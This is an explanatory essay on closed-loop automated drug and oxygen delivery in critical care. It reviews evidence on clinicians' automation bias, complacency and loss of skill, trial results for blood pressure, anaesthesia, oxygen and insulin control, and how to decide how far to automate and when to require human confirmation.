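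Complacency means watching a system less closely because it has seemed reliable. A nurse looking after a newborn whose oxygen is controlled automatically may check the inspired oxygen every few minutes in the first week but only once an hour in the third, because nothing has gone wrong. If the baby's lungs then get worse, the nurse may not notice for most of an hour that the system is giving more oxygen, because of the infrequent checks rather than any false belief about the baby's condition.

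*Use of artificial intelligence in critical care* (Pinsky, Bedoya and colleagues, 2024) divides situational awareness into three parts: recognising what matters in the surroundings, understanding what it means and forecasting what will happen next. Fatigue and a heavy workload erode it, and automation can too. The University of York's *Handling change during operation*, guidance for healthcare organisations, warns that taking staff out of a real-time closed loop puts their situational awareness at significant risk. A nurse who adjusts an insulin infusion by hand knows that the patient's needs have doubled since midnight because she has been raising the rate herself. If a closed loop makes the adjustments, she may know only that glucose has been 140 mg/dL all night. If the loop then stops at four in the morning, she has to work out from the pump's log what rate to start with and why it has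 been rising.

Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about what state the device is in. For example, an anaesthetist might pause automatic control to flush the arterial line and forget to resume it. When the patient's blood pressure falls, she waits for the pump to respond, but automatic control is still paused. The opposite mistake is to think automatic control is off and inject ephedrine by hand while the device is also increasing the norepinephrine dose.

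Loss of skill takes longer to develop. FDA describes it as a decline in the ability to make and carry out decisions that automation now consistently handles. An anaesthetist who has let a closed-loop system control blood pressure for two years may be slow to find the right infusion rate without it, and a trainee who started during that time may never have learned to set the rate manually.

### Bainbridge's argument

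Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, connected several of these problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. Usually that means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

People are poorly suited to monitoring automatic systems. Even a motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice, and an up-to-date picture of the process, which operators build up by controlling it. Takeovers also happen in abnormal situations, which demand more skill than routine work. Bainbridge also noted that automatic control can mask a developing fault by compensating for it. She concluded that the most reliable automatic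 systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

*Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation* recommends that when a patient doesn't respond to fluid as expected, the system should alert the clinician to take over, much as an autopilot alerts a pilot. This is sensible because the software has no useful treatment left to give. But the patient may be bleeding faster than the pump can infuse, or may have a failing heart that more fluid will make worse. The clinician takes over an especially difficult case without having given any of the fluid so far, and must first find out what the system has already tried.

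However, FDA points out that automation can relieve staff of simple readjustments and let them concentrate on the rest of the patient's care. An anaesthetist who isn't constantly changing a pump rate might notice sooner that blood is collecting in the suction bottle. Manual control of norepinephrine is also easy to improve on, because it so often leaves blood pressure outside the intended range.

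Bainbridge's argument is compatible with all of that. A loop can make patients safer on balance and still leave its supervisor less prepared for an emergency than someone who had been controlling the pressure by hand. It would be a mistake to add the loop's benefit to the full value of the old human backup, because the loop may have weakened that backup.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

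The experiment closest to automatic treatment took place at Imperial College London. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues sent 38 intensive care doctors on a simulated ward round of six patients with sepsis (*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 2025). Each patient was a mannequin with a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by one of the researchers.

The doctors chose doses of fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour, saw a recommendation on a screen, and then chose again. They believed the recommendation came from an AI system, but the researchers had written it. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctors would stop the recommended treatment if it were about to be given automatically, which is the most important question for closed loops.

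The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, so about 13 of the 76 would have gone ahead. The abstract's figure of 92% also includes cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion, on the reasonable assumption that the senior would have stopped the treatment. The delay before help arrives has no effect in a simulation, but it matters at night, when the senior doctor is at home and a pump is already running.

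Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for seniors, and the two groups stopped similar shares of the unsafe recommendations. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the treatment to letting it go ahead.

Doctors who rejected a dangerous dose were sometimes still influenced by it. On average, doctors changed their norepinephrine doses by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. Festor and colleagues also measured each change as a fraction of the gap between the doctor's first dose and the recommended one, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. The doctors who moved furthest towards unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for help.

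The doctors would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Some of this is legitimate disagreement, since nobody knows the best doses in sepsis, but it would matter a lot in a loop that is usually right. Suppose that one controller decision in 100 is unsafe and that supervisors stop the same shares of safe and unsafe decisions as in the experiment. In 1,000 decisions, they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones, so fewer than 3% of their interventions would be necessary. Real supervisors would soon learn to intervene less, and they would probably then catch fewer of the unsafe decisions too.

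Several features of the experiment made the unsafe doses easier to catch than they would be on a ward. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, the doctors were under no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively. Festor and colleagues warn that their use of extreme doses may have inflated the share of unsafe doses that doctors stopped.

The screen also gave four kinds of explanation for each recommendation, such as which patient data had influenced it most. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. They looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones, but almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. They looked at the explanations an average of 94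 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, and the sample was too small to confirm or rule out a real difference. The doctors also did not go back to the chart or the monitor more than usual to find out what was wrong. They seem to have recognised a bad dose by comparing it with what they already thought, which is a reason to doubt that adding explanations to a pump's display will help its supervisor much.

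### Wrong output that is harder to check

Doctors do much worse when the error isn't obvious. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

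These figures exaggerate what happens in practice, because no screening product in use is wrong 30% of the time and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. The comparison with the intensive care study is still useful, because any intensive care doctor can recognise a dose of norepinephrine that is far too high, whereas a mammogram rated one category too high looks much like one rated correctly. Sánchez proposes that people catch errors when checking takes little effort, but says that nobody has tested this directly.

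If that is right, most closed-loop faults are difficult to notice. A pump relying on a drifting sensor might raise its infusion rate from 6 to 6.5 micrograms a minute, and then to 7. Each increase fits the displayed blood pressure, so none looks wrong.

A missing warning can also mislead people. In another study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cases without AI. The study was small and its cases contained far more errors than normal, but it is relevant to any device with an alarm. In the earlier example of a glucose sensor that read too high, the low-glucose alarm did not sound. Someone who has learned to rely on the alarm may take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong, and blame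 a headache and shaking hands on something else.

Randomised trials have also tested how well people supervise language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint, reports a trial in which 44 doctors worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult a model. For one group, the model's advice contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases, while the other group got unaltered advice. The group exposed to the errors reasoned less accurately, even though all the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

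*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* is a randomised study that used simulated consultations instead of written cases. The AI made suggestions while the doctor was still gathering information. The study also reports a sign of over-reliance.

Some failures of supervision have little to do with machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. Replacing a controller with an experienced colleague's standing orders might therefore leave much of the problem unsolved. But a controller makes decisions all day and usually gets them right, which gives people a strong reason to stop checking.

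### From advice to automatic action

All of these experiments tested advice rather than automatic treatment. Festor's question about automatic delivery came closest, but it was hypothetical. None of the experiments had an anaesthetist or a nurse supervise a closed loop that was failing. Rinehart's blood-pressure trial did have a person watching a real loop, but nobody needed to override it, so the trial doesn't show how well a supervisor would have done so.

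The results on automation bias probably apply best to automatic treatment. Trusting a displayed pressure because the pump's response matches it is much like trusting an automated rating of a mammogram. The results on complacency probably apply less well, because complacency develops over weeks of reliable service and these sessions lasted about an hour or covered a few dozen images.

The doctors in the simulation also had to look at every recommendation, because someone asked for their opinion of it. A closed loop makes changes without asking anyone, so to stop an unsafe one, a person has to look in time, recognise the problem and act. If a nurse looks in time at half (an invented figure) of a pump's unsafe changes and recognises the problem in 83% of those, she stops about four in ten, even if she always acts immediately.

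Ignoring bad advice from an AI system leaves the patient on the treatment the doctor had already chosen, but ignoring a closed-loop system lets its errors reach the patient, because it acts without waiting for the doctor. Experiments on advice therefore miss the most common failure in supervising a closed loop, which is that the doctor is busy with something else.

A loop does, though, give its supervisor an extra way to notice errors, because an unsafe infusion changes the patient, while an unsafe recommendation has no effect until someone follows it. If the pump gives too much norepinephrine and the sensor is accurate, the blood pressure rises on the monitor and an alarm may sound. Each dose adjustment is usually small, so the supervisor may have several chances to notice before the patient comes to harm. This advantage disappears when the sensor has failed or the loop is masking an illness.

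The 83% figure might be too low for an attentive supervisor watching for gross errors with an accurate sensor, but it is almost certainly too high for a slow drift late in a quiet night shift. A simulator experiment would settle the matter. Researchers would let a loop run perfectly for a few hours, introduce a fault without warning, and time how long the anaesthetist takes to notice it and return the patient to a safe pressure.

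### Does skill fade?

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the screen as the doctor inspects the bowel. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. According to Sánchez, the share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

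*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Norway that followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The trial used a slightly different measure, the share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Study and group | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
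|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced doctors (any adenoma) | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 inexperienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss of skill and no lasting gain. The inexperienced group's detection rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the difference almost disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each procedure. The mix of doctors had changed, because three of the seven, all with detection rates below the group's average before AI, did no more than 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase.

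Neither study randomised anyone, and the Polish one looked back at existing records. A change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the fall in Poland. The Norwegian trial has the stronger design, as it was prospective and covered 5,013 colonoscopies, against 1,443 in the Polish study. However, it counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, so it could miss a decline in skill if doctors first get worse at spotting the smallest growths. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, much of the benefit from this kind of software came from adenomas of 5 mm or less. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

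A few months of using AI may therefore reduce skill, but this is unproven. Neither result applies directly to closed loops, because an endoscopist using AI still steers the instrument and searches the bowel wall, and so keeps practising. A closed loop takes over dose adjustment entirely. By Bainbridge's reasoning, this should lead to a greater loss of skill, but colonoscopy studies can't show whether it does. Regular drills and periods of manual control are the obvious countermeasures.

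### Is a clinician in the loop a real safeguard?

In *Clinician in the loop*, published in the BMJ in May 2026, Toro-Tobon and colleagues criticize the idea that a clinician's review makes medical AI safe. They note that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend such review, but argue that it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They say it also assumes that clinicians already working at the limits of their time and attention can reliably catch errors in complex software.

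One example is a thyroid nodule that a specialist judges to be a harmless cyst and an AI tool marks as highly suspicious. If the specialist accepts the AI's output, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she could face a claim if the nodule turns out to be cancer. The incentives around a closed loop are similar. Leaving the loop on requires nothing of a nurse, but if she switches it off, she has to explain why, run the infusion by hand for the rest of the shift, and answer for any later fall in blood pressure.

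*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026), a viewpoint published in *The Lancet* the following month, similarly argues that human oversight of medical AI is more symbolic than protective, because time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints reduce it to cursory approval.

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) raises a different objection, that on some complex reasoning tasks AI systems alone outperform doctors who have access to the same systems. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors using GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken, scored a median of 76% on written cases, while the model alone scored 92%. On this view, human review can make results worse, and the finding that Festor's doctors would have stopped 29% of safe recommendations is consistent with this. But the written cases gave the model accurate information,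 and people supervise a closed loop largely because its information may be false. A high score on such cases is weak evidence of what a controller will do when the catheter is blocked.

Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* in which van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen argue that a clinician's oversight protects patients only when the clinician understands the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it and can intervene in practice. They want hospitals to build these conditions into how they buy, introduce, monitor and retire AI systems, instead of relying on individual vigilance.

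The conditions were written for medical AI in general, but they are easy to apply to a norepinephrine loop. Knowledge means the nurse knows what a blocked catheter looks like on the monitor, and that a climbing infusion rate at a steady pressure is a warning. Time means she can check often enough to catch a problem before it does harm, which depends on how many other patients she has and how many false alarms interrupt her. Authority means she may stop the loop without first telephoning a doctor. Practical ability means she can reach the control, knows what state the device will be in after she uses it, and can adjust the drug herself quickly enough to keep the patient safe.

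Meeting all four conditions doesn't guarantee that a supervisor will catch a fault. The doctors in Festor's study knew sepsis well, could take as long as they liked, and needed only to say "stop", yet they let about one in six unsafe recommendations go ahead. The conditions are more useful for ruling supervision out. If one is missing, a hazard analysis should give the supervisor no credit for catching that fault.

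This narrows the disagreement between the BMJ's critics and the commentary. They still disagree about whether hospitals have the resources to meet the conditions, and staff time is the hardest to provide. In Rinehart's trial, an investigator with no other duties watched one patient, but a hospital that buys a closed-loop system to save work will not staff it that way.

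## Deciding how much to automate

A fair comparison of automated and manual treatment sets a closed loop with an imperfect supervisor against manual control by a busy person. A hospital might prefer manual control if supervisors miss faults, but the nurse who would have supervised the pump would then have to adjust it by hand, while caring for the same other patients and after the same hours on the night shift.

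### How well manual control works

*Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* (Sriram, Abar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of intensive care nurses who had detailed instructions to adjust the norepinephrine infusion rate by 2 to 5 micrograms per minute every minute or two. The median time to reach the target blood pressure was still 32 minutes, and a quarter of cases took more than 65 minutes. The paper also cites a trial of drugs for shock in which more than two-thirds of hourly pressure readings fell outside the target range, even though patients in trials usually get closer attention than others.

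When manual control falls short, the main reason is probably lack of time rather than lack of skill. A clinician has to notice the reading, walk to the pump, change the rate, wait and look again, while also doing other work. *Automated closed-loop versus manually controlled norepinephrine infusion*, a trial in abdominal surgery, cites the time that manual adjustment can take from other clinical duties as a reason for building a closed loop. The argument is strongest where staff are scarcest. In *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems*, Avital, Snider and colleagues (2022) point to battlefields and mass-casualty events, where nobody may be free to adjust a manual pump.

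People also err in a consistent direction. Anaesthetists often keep patients deeper than necessary to make sure they don't wake, according to Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?*, and doctors react more strongly to low oxygen than to high. A controller's designers can choose how strongly it responds to errors in each direction.

Felippe and colleagues add that a closed loop could act as an "exportable expert", giving patients of less experienced staff nearly as good control as an expert would achieve. This is attractive for small hospitals, but it also means the person standing by to take over may never have been able to do the job well by hand.

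### Trials of blood-pressure control

In *Tight control of mean arterial pressure using a closed loop system* (2024), Coeckelenbergh, Soucy-Proulx and colleagues randomised 53 patients in two French hospitals, most of whom had just had a liver transplant. For two hours in intensive care, either a nurse or a closed loop adjusted norepinephrine to hold mean arterial pressure (the average over the whole heartbeat) between 80 and 90 mmHg. The median patient spent 80% of the time in that range with the loop and 42% with the nurse.

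The trial favoured the loop in two ways. An investigator stayed in the room whenever the loop was running, while the nurses had their usual workload. The target was higher than these nurses were used to, as Coeckelenbergh and colleagues acknowledge. Patients under manual control spent a median of 26% of the time below 80 mmHg, compared with 1% for those under the loop, but many clinicians would not treat a pressure of 75 mmHg. Most would treat a pressure below 65 mmHg, and the median time spent there was zero in both groups, although the difference between the groups was still statistically significant.

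A trial of patients after cardiac surgery gives better evidence on low pressure, because its target was 65 to 75. According to *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure*, a review of existing systems, patients had low pressure for 1.4% of the two hours with the loop and 12.5% with manual control, a difference of about 13 minutes.

*Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* pools the six randomised trials found in adults (215 patients), excluding caesarean sections. Closed loops increased the time blood pressure spent in the target range by 34 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20 to 47) and cut time with low pressure by 18 points (8 to 29). Time with high pressure and the total dose of norepinephrine did not differ significantly.

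These effects are large and unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers' independence is a bigger concern. Rinehart is an author of all five trials that supplied the pooled pressure results, and he part-owns Sironis, the company that developed the system in Coeckelenbergh's trial. Sironis did not fund that trial, but a hospital could be more confident in the result if an unconnected team had repeated it.

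### Trials of anaesthesia, oxygen, ventilation and insulin

Closed-loop anaesthesia guided by EEG has been tested in more patients. *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* (Eichhorn, 2026) reports a meta-analysis of 17 randomised trials with 1,898 patients. The controllers used the bispectral index (BIS), a number from 0 to 100 that a monitor calculates from the EEG, with lower values meaning deeper anaesthesia. Compared with manual control, closed loops increased the share of time patients spent within 10 units of the target by 17.6 percentage points, or about 21 minutes in a two-hour operation. Patients spent less time too deep (below 40) and no more time too light (above 60). They received as much propofol and vasopressor as patients under manual control.

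These results don't fully support the meta-analysis's conclusion that closed loops have a "superior safety profile". BIS is the number the controller was built to control, so success on it mainly shows that the controller works. Medical Dialogues reports that the breathing tube was removed 1.7 minutes sooner, a difference few patients would notice. Less deep anaesthesia might reduce delirium after surgery, but Eichhorn's summary includes no result for it. *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, an earlier meta-analysis by Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann, called the technology a research tool with an uncertain balance of risk and benefit.

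*Closed–loop oxygen control improves oxygenation in pediatric patients under high–flow nasal oxygen* (Sandal, Ceylan and colleagues, 2022) compared automatic and manual oxygen control in 23 children in three Turkish intensive care units. Each child had two hours of each, in random order. Oxygen saturation was in the best range for a median of 91% of the time under automatic control and 63% under manual control. No research staff were present in either period, so this comparison is closer to normal care than the blood-pressure trials are. Hamilton Medical, which makes the device, is among the researchers' affiliations.

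Most of the improvement came from avoiding too much oxygen. Time with saturation slightly above the best range fell from 20% to 6%, while the median time below 88% was zero in both periods. The median number of manual adjustments fell from one every two hours to none, which saved little labour. Manual control did badly because a child's saturation changes far more often than once every two hours.

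Evidence on automated ventilation is weaker. *Clinical Performance and Safety of Closed-Loop Systems*, a 2017 meta-analysis, pooled eight studies and found that automation improved time on target by somewhere between 1.5 and 23 percentage points. A gain of only 1.5 points would hardly justify buying a new machine.

For diabetes, the same meta-analysis gives a range of 11.5 to 31 points, also from eight studies, most or all of which predate the insulin systems now on sale. *Feasibility of fully automated closed-loop glucose control using continuous subcutaneous glucose measurements* (Leelarathna, English and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial that randomised 24 intensive care patients to a closed loop or the unit's paper protocol for up to 48 hours. Glucose was between 108 and 144 mg/dL for a median of 54% of the time with the loop and 18.5% with the protocol, and nobody in either group had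 a reading below 72 mg/dL.

Those two percentages exaggerate the difference, because the paper protocol aimed for 126 to 180 mg/dL. A nurse who followed it perfectly could have scored badly. Time above 180 mg/dL is a fairer measure because that was too high for both groups, and the loop still did much better on it (7% against 27%).

### A better number or a healthier patient

None of these trials shows that patients live longer or have fewer complications with a closed loop. In the pooled blood-pressure trials, the risk of a major adverse event was 0.73 times as high with the loop, but the confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 3.44, so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction to a tripling. None of the trials that compared time in intensive care found a significant difference.

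The trials were too small to show whether closed loops reduce complications. If 31% of patients have a serious complication after major surgery and a closed loop reduces that to 25%, a trial would need about 1,750 patients, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The six trials had 215 patients in total, and most ran the loop for only a few hours.

An outcome can also seem clinical but measure what the controller does. In the septic shock trial, shock lasted a median of 28.5 hours with closed-loop control and 57.5 hours without it, according to the review of existing systems. But the trial defined shock as over when norepinephrine stopped, and the controller was designed to reduce norepinephrine whenever blood pressure allowed. In the first 28 days, closed-loop patients had a median of 3 days out of intensive care and control patients had 7, a difference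 that could easily be chance. Coming off the drug a day earlier has some value, but the trial didn't show that patients left intensive care sooner.

A loop may also hold patients precisely at the wrong target. The American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025) reports a trial in which 571 surgical patients had a blood pressure target based on their own night-time readings and another 571 had the routine target of at least 65 mmHg. Serious complications occurred in 34% of the personalized group and 31% of the routine group, and none of the 22 secondary outcomes differed significantly. The trial did not test closed loops, but it weakens the assumption that fine-tuning blood pressure must help. Coeckelenbergh's loop held its patients between 80 and 90 mmHg, whereas a systematic review of critically ill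 patients on vasopressors, cited by Sriram and colleagues, found no survival benefit from targets above 70 mmHg and more heart rhythm disturbances.

The benefit of keeping a measurement within its target range depends on the measurement. Very low glucose is itself harmful, so a loop that prevents it helps the patient directly. During anaesthesia, a bispectral index (BIS) of 38 instead of 45 causes no visible harm at the time. Blood pressure falls between these two cases, because a reading of 40 is an emergency but a reading of 78 may be unimportant.

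### Choosing a degree of automation

A designer or hospital can decide how much to automate by asking what happens to the patient if the machine waits for a person to confirm the treatment, and what happens if it doesn't wait. The answers depend on how fast harm develops, whether the treatment can be undone, how good the sensor is, who is present and how long confirmation takes.

It makes sense to start with the sensor, because a poor one rules out most of the options. It has to be accurate and measure something close to what matters. A pulse oximeter can correctly read a saturation of 95% while carbon dioxide builds up in the patient's blood. If the measurement is too unreliable or too remote from the patient's problem, the software should only advise. Someone then has to examine the patient, because a person who just presses a confirmation button usually sees the same misleading number.

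If the sensor is good enough, the next step is to compare how long an untreated problem takes to do harm with how long a person takes to respond to a request for confirmation. When a patient can safely wait, the system can ask for confirmation, which is worth having for treatments that are hard to undo. The machine has to act by itself if the patient can't wait. An implanted defibrillator is the extreme case, since a person whose heart has stopped pumping can't confirm the treatment.

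A closed-loop system can harm a patient without any human action. A supervised closed loop is reasonable if a competent person is close enough to notice an error and stop it in time. Otherwise, the loop should give only treatment whose worst plausible error the patient could survive until help arrives. If treatment can't be limited in this way, the patient needs to be somewhere with more staff, or the treatment should stay manual.

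When a patient needs two treatments, the choice of which to automate often depends on how easily each can be reversed. Norepinephrine wears off within minutes of stopping the pump, but a litre of fluid cannot be removed quickly. In a trial by Joosten and colleagues with 38 surgical patients, a closed loop controlled the norepinephrine while a separate system only advised on fluid. This division fits the difference in reversibility, though the team may have had other reasons for it.

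Equipment can change how reversible a treatment is. An ordinary insulin pump can only stop giving insulin, but Leelarathna's system could also counteract insulin it had already given, because it had a second pump with a 20% sugar solution. Half the patients in the closed-loop group received some of this solution.

The table applies the criteria to three treatments. Its entries are rough judgements about typical patients, and a particular patient could differ.

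| | Oxygen on a ward | Norepinephrine in theatre | Insulin at home overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for an untreated problem to do harm | Minutes if oxygen is very low, longer if it is too high | Minutes | An hour or so if glucose is falling, many hours if it is high |
| How long an excess dose acts after delivery stops | Minutes | Minutes | Several hours |
| What the sensor can miss | Carbon dioxide; true saturation during movement | Bleeding; poor blood flow to organs | Rapid changes in glucose; a faulty sensor |
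| Who is present | A nurse with several other patients | An anaesthetist in the room | Nobody awake |
| Cost of confirming each change | Minutes each time, while the nurse walks over | Seconds each time, about a thousand times | Up to 96 wakings in eight hours |
| Suitable degree of automation | Automatic changes, with a compulsory review when the need for oxygen rises | Supervised closed loop | Closed loop with small doses and no supervisor |

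On a ward, the nurse is too far away to confirm each change in oxygen and too busy to watch the loop. Automatic changes are acceptable because oxygen acts quickly and an excess is easy to reverse. The main danger is that the extra oxygen can hide failing lungs.

The loop should therefore give the extra oxygen at once and call the nurse, who has to examine the patient and approve the higher level within, say, ten minutes. Asking first would leave the patient short of oxygen while the nurse walked over. People with some chronic lung diseases need a lower saturation target, because too much oxygen can make them retain carbon dioxide, and a clinician has to set that target before the loop starts. Sandal's trial took place in intensive care, so it is evidence that the loop controls oxygen well but provides little evidence of how quickly a ward nurse would respond.

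**Norepinephrine in theatre.** The anaesthetist is present, knows the drug and can rely on an arterial catheter to measure blood pressure. She should choose the target and start the loop, then supervise without approving each dose change. This decision applies only during the operation. The loop should not keep running after the patient moves to a ward where nobody is close enough to stop an overdose in time.

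A decision to automate also applies only to the drug the loop was tested with. Sriram and colleagues used the same type of controller (PID) to give two drugs to anaesthetised pigs. With clevidipine, which lowers blood pressure, pressure was within 5 mmHg of the target 94% of the time. With norepinephrine, it was within that range 57% of the time and never settled there. The pigs were having surgery at the same time, which disturbed the results, so the drug may not explain the whole difference.

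On reversibility alone, insulin is the treatment that most needs human confirmation, because it keeps working for hours. But at home overnight, the only person who could confirm a dose is asleep. A system that woke her every five minutes would be unusable, and one that waited until morning couldn't treat her during the night.

Automating small insulin doses overnight is justified because the alternative is a conventional pump, which infuses insulin at a preset rate whatever happens to glucose. A closed loop can at least stop when glucose falls. Keeping doses small limits the harm from a brief false reading but not from a persistent one, as the earlier worked example showed, and a sleeping user can't be relied on to catch the error. Large corrections can wait until the user is awake to approve them. The case for automation is weaker for someone who lives alone and no longer feels the symptoms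 of low glucose, and stronger if a partner or parent can hear the alarm.

### Should a person confirm every action?

Requiring confirmation for everything is the simplest policy, and there are good arguments for it. A person can recognise an absurd dose, and doctors in Festor's simulation stopped 83% of the unsafe ones. Confirmation also counters masking, because each request shows the clinician a dose increase that a steady blood pressure would hide. It also makes clear who made the decision.

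Waiting for an anaesthetist to confirm changes delays treatment. Suppose the software groups its changes so that she confirms one every five minutes, or 48 in a four-hour operation. If she takes an average of 40 seconds to respond, the delays add up to 32 minutes. Suppose also that one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous and that she stops 83% of those. She will then stop about one dangerous dose every 25 operations, and the delays over those operations will total about 13 hours.

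If approving has become a habit and the anaesthetist stops only 20%, she will catch one in about every 104 operations, and the waiting will add up to 56 hours. All of these figures except the 83% are invented. Most of the waiting would do no harm, because most changes are small. But urgent changes tend to come when the patient is bleeding or reacting to a drug, and the anaesthetist is already busy then.

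Whether confirmation is worth the delay depends on how much harm the dangerous dose would have done without it. A norepinephrine rate that is somewhat too high shows on the monitor within minutes, and a supervisor can turn it down before it does much damage, so confirmation adds little to supervision. Noticing afterwards is much less useful for a large injection of insulin or a litre of fluid, and 13 hours of mostly harmless waiting might then be justified.

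Confirmation can be worse than supervision once clicking becomes routine. Each request makes the anaesthetist look away from the patient to press a button. A designer who counts her as a safeguard may also leave out an automatic limit that would have worked better. When a bad dose gets through, the log shows that she approved it, which makes the failure look like hers.

A rule that a person must always confirm looks wrong, because it requires the same confirmation for a two-microgram change in norepinephrine as for a litre of fluid and uses up attention on the changes that least need it. None of the trials described above compared confirmation with supervision of the same loop, so this view is based on reasoning and on experiments with advice. Confirmation works best for actions that are rare, hard to undo and not urgent.

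A closed-loop system can deliver every dose automatically while a clinician still sets the target that governs those doses. Avital and colleagues use a four-level scale on which a person sets the target at level two and the system sets it at level three. At level four, the system also chooses the type of therapy and when to start or stop it. All ten fluid systems in their review were at level two or below. A system can also prompt the clinician to review a trend, such as a tripling of the infusion rate in an hour, which preserves much of the awareness she would have had from confirming each dose.

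A hospital that chooses to require clinician confirmation should find out how easily that requirement can be switched off. Avital and colleagues note that a system awaiting a clinician's approval can become fully autonomous if the requirement is dropped. Evidence from its supervised use would not carry over, even with the same controller, because clinicians had been filtering its doses.

### When the controller is learned

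Most of the evidence of benefit comes from controllers with rules that engineers wrote. All six blood-pressure trials used fuzzy logic, PID or other explicit rules. Medical Dialogues mentions machine learning in some anaesthesia prototypes, but the meta-analysis can't show that a learned controller would do as well as the older designs, so a manufacturer who replaces the rules with a neural network has to show the benefit again.

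A learned controller also makes the worst plausible error harder to estimate. With the proportional phenylephrine controller described earlier, anyone can use the formula to calculate the pump rate for any reading. A neural network with the same inputs might usually set similar rates but set the maximum after some unusual sequence of readings. Unless testing or mathematical analysis rules that out, whoever decides how much to automate should assume that the controller can deliver the largest dose its limits allow at any moment. A treatment that was safe enough to run unsupervised with the proportional controller may therefore need supervision with a neural network.

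A controller can adapt to each patient and still be understood by engineers. Leelarathna's controller adapted by updating two values, one that corrected for its recent prediction errors and one that estimated how much insulin the patient needed to keep glucose steady. An engineer can say what each value means, put limits on it and notice when it becomes implausible. Engineers usually can't interpret the thousands of individual values inside a neural network in this way.

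A confirmation step can be a less effective precaution when the controller is learned, because the hope is that it will find doses clinicians would not have chosen. When it proposes one, the anaesthetist has no rule to check it against and can only compare it with her own judgement. If she rejects whatever looks unfamiliar, the patient gets ordinary care after a delay, and if she accepts it, her approval adds no protection. The doctors in Festor's study would have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, which suggests how often good but unexpected doses might be rejected.

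Requiring a clinician to confirm each proposal from a learned controller is still useful when there is time for the clinician to examine the patient and think. When there isn't, the better precaution is to limit how much the controller can change, for example by letting it adjust the infusion only within a narrow range around the rate that a simple PID controller would set. Its worst error is then little worse than the PID controller's, and a trial can test whether the learned part works better than the PID controller alone.

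## Limiting what the machine may do and choosing its fallback

Keeping a learned controller's infusion rate close to that of a simple controller protects the patient even when nobody is watching the pump. Engineers can add many other limits that work without a person, but each will at some point withhold treatment from a patient who needs it. Whoever sets a limit has to consider both a patient whose sensor has failed and one who is really bleeding.

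### Before automatic control starts

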